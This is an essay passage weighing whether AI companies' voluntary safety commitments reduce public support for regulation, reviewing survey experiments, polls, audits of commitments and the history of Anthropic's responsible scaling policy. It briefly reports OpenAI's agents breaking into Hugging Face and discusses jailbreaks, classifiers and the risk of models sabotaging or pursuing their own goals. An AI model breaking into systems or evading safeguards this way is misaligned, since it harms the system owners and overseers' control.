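Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, asked about laws that would require a practice a company had already adopted. Their examples include sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, the subject of the campaign that Holden Karnofsky takes as a model for AI. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes the project, uses McDonald's as an example. If the chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, its customers might conclude that the market is taking care of the problem and no law is necessary, or they might take the announcement as a sign that cages are a real problem that calls for a law.

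In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that corporate announcements can increase support for legislation, and that the effects varied with people's political orientation. The researchers suggest that legislators who want a law could use corporate endorsements when explaining the issue to the public.

The disagreement with Malhotra and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams asked about different laws. A company that has switched to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is possible and affordable, which makes a law requiring it look practical. The same switch might make a ban on selling eggs look unnecessary. None of these experiments varied only how far the law went beyond the company's practice, so this explanation is a guess.

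If it is right, the effect of engagement on AI law depends on which law people have in mind. Companies that voluntarily publish the results of dangerous-capability tests could raise support for a law requiring every company to do so, but lower support for a halt to training more powerful models. Karnofsky, who regards company measures as prototypes for regulation, could then be right that engagement helps the laws he cares about, while PauseAI, which wants much stricter limits, could be right that it hurts theirs.

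Public reaction is only one of several ways that voluntary practice can affect a law. Dana and Nadler point to earlier research suggesting that some firms adopt expensive measures to trigger tougher regulation, which raises their rivals' costs. Regulators can also demand more of a firm once it shows it can do better.

### Credible promises and accusations of greenwashing

Two further experiments come from Switzerland. The first used a national referendum on how Swiss firms should behave abroad. In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) surveyed 1,564 people, about 60 per cent of whom initially supported state intervention. Learning about corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

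If a respected outside evaluator such as METR makes people believe a company's promise that they would otherwise dismiss, its involvement could reduce support for a law more than the promise alone would have. This is the legitimation objection, and the Swiss result is some of the better evidence for it. But the result doesn't show whether people were right to find the credible initiatives reassuring.

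A later Swiss study asked whether public criticism can reverse the effect. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, starts from a simple account of why people want rules:

R = R(P(L), M(L)).

When people think firms are already doing more, they expect less good from another rule and think further action would cost firms more, so they want less additional regulation. An accusation of greenwashing, meaning that a firm exaggerates how green it is, should make people think firms are doing less and so bring back the demand for regulation.

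Kolcava tested this on 2,112 Swiss people of voting age in late 2019. Each person read about either retailers and their disposable plastic or car importers and their vehicles' emissions. A comparison group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another group read that firms saw themselves as environmental pioneers and were already cutting the damage. The retailers, for example, promised to save at least 12,000 tonnes of plastic packaging by the end of 2020, almost 5 per cent of household plastic waste. A third group read the same claims, followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the firms of exaggeration. In the retail version, experts said disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones, and readers saw a warning that companies' green claims were often lies.

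The accusation damaged the firms' reputation but barely changed support for regulation. On a seven-point scale, it lowered people's belief that the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points compared with the neutral text, and their belief that protecting the environment was in the firms' own interest by 0.48 points.

| Change in support, compared with the neutral text (seven-point scale) | Firms' claims only | Claims and accusation |
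|---|---|---|
| Plastic: compulsory reporting | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| Plastic: law to cut disposable products | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Cars: compulsory reporting | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| Cars: law to cut petrol and diesel cars | +0.14 | +0.18 |

Only the rise in support for compulsory reporting by car importers came close to statistical significance. It was also the only case where the accusation made a significant difference compared with the claims alone.

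The firms' claims did not significantly reduce support for regulation in either industry, so there was little lost support for the accusation to restore. The result therefore doesn't show that criticism can't reverse the effect of voluntary promises. The estimates are also imprecise. For the plastics law, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in support of almost 0.4 points to a small rise.

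The averages seem to hide opposite reactions. People on the left and people with strong environmental views became less supportive of regulation after reading the firms' claims, and the accusation did not raise their support above the comparison group's. People on the right and people who cared less about the issue became slightly more supportive after reading the claims, though not significantly so. After the accusation, support in some of these groups was significantly higher than in the comparison group. Kolcava suggests that people on the right may see a law as a minimum standard that responsible firms already meet. Political leaning was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

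Malhotra and colleagues also found that voluntary action reassured activists. If something similar holds for AI, voluntary commitments would reassure the people who most want regulation, whom campaigners rely on. Those who became more favourable would mostly be people who had not been asking for a law.

Kolcava concludes that broad but shallow action by an industry can survive public criticism, because criticism changes what people think of the firms without changing what they want from the government. He therefore puts more weight on organised campaigns and on ambitious targets with deadlines, backed by provisions that impose binding rules if firms miss them. Such a provision would also make it harder for AI companies to drop a promise once legislators lose interest.

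### Experiments on AI

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about AI companies' voluntary safety measures changes support for a law. In the closest study, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between proposals that differed at random in several features at once: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

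People in seven countries chose safety over innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points, but preferred governments to technology firms as rule-makers by only 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government, those in Brazil slightly favoured the firms, and those in India and South Africa showed no clear preference. Overall, respondents wanted governments to make the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in the workplace.

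This suggests that people care more about what rules achieve than about who writes them. A company's self-imposed rule that plainly aims at safety could therefore satisfy many people who say they prefer government rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell participants that firms had already acted, so their results can't show whether such action reduces demand for a law.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell some people that all the leading companies have frontier safety frameworks, tell others that only half do, and tell the rest nothing. They could also tell a random half of the people in the first two groups that an outside evaluator had reviewed the frameworks. Everyone would then answer one question about a law requiring the same measures and another about a much stricter law. Comparing the reviewed and unreviewed versions would give a direct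 estimate of legitimation, at least among the public, and comparing answers about the two laws would test whether Karnofsky and PauseAI face different effects. If researchers also recruited legislative staff, the experiment would provide evidence about the people who draft bills.

### Polls since the 2023 commitments

Without that experiment, polls are a rough check. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. If promises like these had greatly reassured Americans, support for regulation should be low by now.

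Public support for AI regulation is high. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 65 per cent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Similarly, 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 per cent preferred company-led ones. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50 per cent. The institute, an AI policy think tank, recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join.

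In the same month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults. Four in five would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 per cent would give the government the final say, 16 per cent would give it to the company, and the rest were unsure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that by the autumn 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

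It is harder to tell whether support has fallen since 2023, because pollsters rarely repeat a question. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), published a few weeks after the White House commitments, reported that 56 per cent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 per cent did not. The 65 per cent for required review in 2026 does not show a rise from 56, since the questions describe different policies and one of them offers voluntary review as the alternative. A University of Maryland survey did repeat a question, but its comparison starts in 2024, after the companies had made their promises. The share who wanted companies to disclose to the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions rose from 72 to 74 per cent.

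Even a better series of polls would not isolate the effect of the promises. Suppose support for a law rose from 60 to 65 per cent after companies made them. The promises lowered support by 10 points if worrying news would otherwise have pushed it to 75 per cent, but they may have raised it by 5 points if it would otherwise have stayed at 60. The polls would show the same rise in either case. Because the promises were national news, no group of Americans can show what public opinion would have been without them.

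Any of several other events could have raised support for regulation by more than voluntary commitments lowered it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in common software. In July, after the AI Policy Institute and Verasight polls but before the autumn poll, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Company leaders then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

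The polls rule out the strongest version of the objection, that company promises leave the public satisfied without a law, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. They also show little about people who know what the companies promised, because most voters have probably never heard of a frontier safety framework. In the experiments, by contrast, everyone in the relevant group had just read about the companies' measures.

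### How far the environmental results carry over

One difference is how settled people's opinions are. Before reading anything about firms, 44 per cent of Kolcava's Swiss sample had named either plastic waste or car emissions as the country's most important environmental issue. People who have already heard the arguments have less reason to change their minds, which may be why the firms' claims had so little effect. Few people have firm views on neonicotinoids, which may have made their opinions easier to sway.

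AI resembles both cases. Whether to regulate it is an increasingly familiar question, and 74 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected it to become a more important political issue. Voluntary commitments are unlikely to change many minds about that. Most people have no settled view on narrower questions, such as who should test a model for dangerous abilities or what result should stop its release. Companies' promises could change more minds on these details, which make up much of the content of a law.

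Support for extreme measures may also be fragile. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules on AI, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety and security requirements, only 38 per cent did. Those requirements were not voluntary, so the comparison does not directly test the effect of company promises. But the 19-point drop shows that support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternative, which fits the pattern in the experiments on tuna and plastic.

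Public distrust of AI companies may limit how much their voluntary action weakens support for regulation. In the 2023 poll that Axios reported, 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Verasight found that 43 per cent of adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly benefited the companies, while only 9 per cent thought they mainly protected the public. If only credible initiatives substantially reduce support for a law, a bare promise from an AI company should do little harm. Involving outsiders might then do more harm, because they supply the trust that the companies lack.

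The evidence on whether trust in companies affects support for AI regulation is mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link across the seven countries they studied. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that the relationship depended on whether the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. People who trust a company may want less regulation because they see less danger in its products. If so, an evaluator who publishes alarming test results could increase support for regulation.

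The largest gap in this evidence is between what people say in a survey and what they do. A respondent who stops supporting a tuna ban might never have written to a politician about it anyway. Conversely, a funder who moves money from a campaign to an evaluation group may support a law as strongly as ever, so the campaign's loss would not show up in an opinion survey. Gabriel Alfour's complaint that engagement gives worried people something else to do is about this kind of shift in effort. An experiment could come closer to measuring it by giving people a petition to sign or some money to donate after they read about the companies.

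Public support is also only loosely connected to law. President Trump pushed back against slowing AI development while most Americans thought it was moving too fast, and 67 per cent disapproved of how he was handling the issue. On a subject as technical as AI safety, a few dozen legislators and their staff may matter more than a shift of several points in public opinion. They are also far more likely than voters to have read a company's safety policy or met its employees. Of Malhotra and colleagues' results, those for officials should therefore worry supporters of engagement most, since modest voluntary programmes weakened officials' support for regulation too.

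## Audits of whether companies kept their promises

Anyone who stops asking for a law because AI companies have promised to behave well is relying on them to keep their promises. Several groups have checked whether the companies have done so, mostly by comparing the wording of a promise with what each company had published about its own conduct. Their results are therefore better evidence of visible compliance than of safety.

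### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

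*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
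|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outsiders attack models in search of dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | To protect unreleased models from theft and leaks | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | To make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
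| Public reporting | To publish models' abilities, limits and test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To advance safety and privacy, protect children and empower safety teams | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To apply AI to problems such as cancer, and teach people about it | 3 | 35% |

The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

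Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting them, and the average score was 17 per cent. Both figures count Palantir as a zero. Palantir gets full marks in the detailed tables because it doesn't appear to develop frontier models, and using that score raises the average to 23 per cent.

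Half of the 16 companies also earned all four watermarking points by default, because their main models don't produce sound or images. Without those indicators, Anthropic's score falls from 80 to 77 per cent. Palantir earned seven of its 14 points by default, and its score falls from 47 to 30 per cent without the indicators that don't apply to it.

### How one indicator worked

In their commitment on model weights, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to notice employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues gave a company this point only if it described such a programme for its own models or AI services.

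The researchers gathered each company's main documents and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find others. Two of them then scored every company separately, recording a source and a quotation for each decision. The two disagreed on about a quarter of the study's 480 scores, and all four researchers discussed those cases until they agreed.

Anthropic earned the point because its responsible scaling policy mentions an insider risk programme. Nvidia and Salesforce offer insider threat detection to their customers, but neither said it used the service to protect its own AI, so both scored zero.

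OpenAI also scored zero. The source listed beside that score is a 2024 news article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Wang and colleagues did not count journalism as evidence, because they wanted each company to control its score through what it chose to publish. OpenAI may therefore have had the programme it promised and still scored zero.

### What the scores leave open

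A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. But at least one company met each security indicator, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without putting their models at risk.

A point can also overstate how well a company kept its promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise was so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against that goal.

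The scores are weakest as evidence that the commitments changed what companies did, because some of the practices that earned points are older than the commitments. Meta earned two points for climate research and AI courses that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through a task force announced in 2019.

The pattern across companies has the same problem. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical guidance for its members, which may have helped them comply, but careful companies may also have been more likely to join.

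Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments:

- The wording should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.
- The promises should fit each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask for better protection of model weights from a company that doesn't develop models.
- Companies should publish proof, for example in a report six months after signing that also makes clear what they changed because of the commitment.

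The last recommendation would do the most to measure whether promises changed what companies did, although the companies themselves would be judging what they would have done otherwise. All three are easy to include while a promise is being drafted, so outsiders who help with the drafting have something concrete to ask for. The White House had already adopted part of the advice in 2024, when its commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks to suit their platforms.

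### The Seoul promises

The next large set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish the details.

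*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes this commitment as more real than almost any other possible one. Stein-Perlman also complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contained or whether the companies followed them, and noted only that those three had safety plans and others didn't. If he was right, companies were getting credit just for having a document, which is how legitimation would work.

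When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the signatories and found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by models.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, although xAI's was still a draft. Ten of the 12 were among the 16 original signatories. The six signatories without a published policy were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai).

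The timing of the companies' safety policies is some of the better evidence that a voluntary promise changed what companies did. The number of published policies rose from three to 12 in the ten months after the companies made the promise, then stopped rising. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted 12 in December 2025, although four more companies had joined the commitments by then. If a general trend towards publishing had caused the rise, it would probably have continued after the deadline. However, the remaining companies may have been the least willing to publish, and some of those that did publish may have been preparing for regulation in Europe.

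### The quality of the frameworks

A company can publish a framework on time without committing itself to much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

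Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure severity. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

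Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, so they also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it copied whichever of the 12 companies did best. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
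| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding and modelling risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though the missing practices would cost little money. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. One explanation is that companies don't want to lose freedom, since an executive with authority over risk can delay a product. If so, outsiders won't get companies to adopt these practices just by making them cheaper.

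Like the White House audit, these scores are based on documents, so a company could score poorly despite following good unwritten procedures, or score well for written procedures it ignores. Stelling and colleagues also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on whether it was good. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

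### The AI Safety Index

The broadest regular rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed.

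Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
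| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for this. They graded those companies above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

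The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework almost 16 months after the Seoul deadline. The reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

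A company's score depends heavily on who is grading. The institute's panel graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's criteria and gave Anthropic a B−, while SaferAI itself had given it 34 per cent a few months earlier. Anthropic had revised its policy in between, but the panel thought the revision had weakened it. Both ratings put Anthropic first, so a company's rank is probably more informative than its score.

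Some readers will doubt that the Future of Life Institute is neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. In February 2026, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement, which the institute promotes, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

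Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. Meta published its own while it was also releasing open models.

### A company's own account

Anthropic keeps a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues praised an earlier version for listing every commitment beside the company's actions, and recommended the approach to other companies. Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026, three weeks after the index came out. The page now groups the company's actions by topic, with labels naming related commitments. The labels include the Seoul commitments and an international code of conduct, but not the 2023 White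 House commitments, so a reader can't easily use them to repeat the White House audit.

The page contains evidence that would probably raise Anthropic's score if the audit were repeated. In the original audit, Anthropic earned no points for addressing society's greatest challenges or for advancing privacy. By 2026 it described a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health and education, and settings that let customers keep their data out of training. It also described checks on each user's access to its models during testing, but did not say whether it limits access to model weights to people who need it for their work, as the White House indicator required.

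Anthropic's account of its most contested decision differs sharply from the reviewers'. The company writes that it updated its responsible scaling policy in February 2026 "to reflect our current understanding of AI" and that the policy maintains its commitment to safety. It does not mention there that the new version dropped the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back", recommends reversing it, and quotes a reviewer who thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

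Anthropic's page describes what the company does in more detail than any outside auditor could have compiled, but it is a poor source on what the company has stopped doing. Stelling and colleagues had the same difficulty with the frameworks, where some commitments had weakened without explanation. When a company doesn't publish a list of changes, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

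### Whether ratings changed behaviour

The Future of Life Institute intends its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Such pressure works only if customers, recruits or legislators take notice of the grades.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He noted as evidence that more than half of the companies had completed it, after little or no interest at first. But Tegmark has a stake in the index's success, and completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade a little just by replying. xAI also failed to reply for the first time since the first edition.

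The companies' grades have both risen and fallen. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes a magazine's account of the first index, in which Anthropic got a C, five other companies got D+ or lower and Meta failed. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since risen to C and Meta to D+. But since the winter of 2025, one company's overall grade has risen and four have fallen. The latest edition added indicators on military use and serious incidents, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct.

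Bad publicity didn't have a consistent effect either. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their poor grades. By the following summer, Meta had improved, with a more detailed framework and more testing, while DeepSeek and xAI had dropped to an F. The Midas Project had criticised xAI and Mistral in February 2025. xAI turned its draft into a published framework, but Mistral published nothing.

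Meta and xAI are the best candidates for companies that changed a practice in response to a poor rating. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were expanding their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The threat of a law alone could explain both changes. Anthropic's new health and education programmes also followed a low score, but they promote its products, and the company has not linked them to the audit.

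There is less evidence that companies match a rival's better practice. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Companies have moved in the same direction most clearly in weakening their promises to pause. Even that brought little visible penalty in the ratings. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and its framework still ranked first, so a company that leads a weak field can weaken its commitments somewhat without losing its lead.

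Ratings may have more effect by informing people outside the companies. In a 2024 study described by Wang and colleagues, Kogen examined an older index that has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. An AI rating that worked this way would strengthen public pressure on companies, even if its creators had hoped to persuade the companies directly.

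## The record of one idea companies adopted: responsible scaling policies

Audits compare what companies promised with what they had done by a certain date. The responsible scaling policy (RSP) has a long enough history to show two things audits can't: where a promise came from and what happened once it became hard to keep. Outsiders pitched the idea in 2023, Anthropic adopted it that September, and 11 other companies followed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the part that had made the policy famous.

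### The pitch

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and promote it to companies. He was an unusual outsider because his wife had co-founded Anthropic. He began advising the company on its policy about a year after it took effect, joined the staff in January 2025 and led the policy's 2026 revision. Much of the public evidence about what the policy achieved is his own account, and he has a stake in both the idea and the company.

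Anthropic's first version grouped the promised safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need.

Karnofsky had three goals for these policies. He wanted to push companies to build safeguards quickly, since a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary would be embarrassed not to have it. He wanted a testbed for regulation, because legislators find it easier to require what several companies already do. And he hoped to build common knowledge about risk by tying tests of dangerous abilities to specific ways a model could do harm.

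He says that a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. He thought a few companies with a long lead might slow down somewhat, but the plan did not depend on it. METR's introduction to the idea even suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue its work if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

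Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the policy's third version that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. Williams and Freund count 11 adopters besides Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. The nine other than OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks only after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where most of them had promised to do so. Anthropic's example gave governments something specific to ask for, but on its own it seems to have led only two rivals to adopt frameworks.

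### A route to a pause or a substitute for one

People who feared advanced AI disagreed from the start about what these policies were for. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued in 2023 that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and would do better to get that condition written into RSPs. He expected companies to accept strict conditions on future models more readily than limits on current ones, because profits they have not yet made are easier to give up. Karnofsky argued that a conditional pause could win much wider support than an immediate one, because people who thought the risk was small could still agree to pause if certain warning signs appeared.

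Others thought the condition would never make a company pause. The 2023 essay *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* expected the framework to be "negative by default" and proposed starting from risk management methods already used in other industries. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, wanted people to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and to press for limits on the computing power companies could use. People who agreed with him thought the promise to pause later was replacing demands for an immediate slowdown.

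Hubinger has since pointed out that his argument depended on governments turning the policies into law. But he had also predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the market's probability was about zero by April 2026.

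### What the policy changed at Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example of success is protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic blocks help with chemical and biological weapons using classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users type and what the model answers. Karnofsky believes these defences are stronger than they would have been without "something very much like the RSP".

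Karnofsky's explanation is mostly about organisation. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy called for them. Engineers also had to build them into the company's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the cloud companies that also sell Claude to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy made the goal official, and a Responsible Scaling Officer met the departments regularly to hold them to it. Karnofsky thinks that without this, only some teams would have cared and the result would have been weak.

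Publishing the results also helped. When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky says employees who want to loosen a classifier now often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Supporters of engagement use the term "incentive gradient" for small deterrents like this.

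This is unusually specific testimony that the policy made a difference, but it is one insider's judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic had many employees who worried about biological weapons before METR proposed anything, and it might have built the classifiers without the policy. Some other companies have since installed similar ones, either because Anthropic's example spread or because companies with capable models tend to adopt this safeguard anyway.

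The size of the benefit is also in dispute. Habryka believes that someone willing to spend about ten hours can get almost any model to answer a particular forbidden question, which would hardly delay anyone serious about making a weapon. He admits that he has thought about the subject for only about five hours. Jailbreaks that work on every question are much harder to find, and the UK AI Security Institute took months to produce one. Karnofsky himself is unsure that the protection was worth all the effort Anthropic put into it.

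Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security team faster and to focus on preventing theft of model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's network, to make it hard for a thief to copy out a file as large as a model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer against all kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated employees who already had access to the weights.

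Anthropic's policy did worst at its goal of creating common knowledge about risk. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could show to governments and rivals. Instead its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

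### Thresholds that were too costly to cross

Protections at the ASL-3 level turned out to be manageable, but people inside and outside Anthropic generally understood the higher levels to require defending model weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership thought the company's models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

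Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have meant stopping or slowing down, perhaps for years. Karnofsky says this put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.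 Two weeks after the determination, the new version of the policy removed the threshold.

This sequence is equally consistent with Karnofsky's account of distorted incentives and with the critics' expectation that a company will change a rule when it is about to apply. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, which is evidence against the idea that one model prompted it, but he could already see then that the thresholds were approaching.

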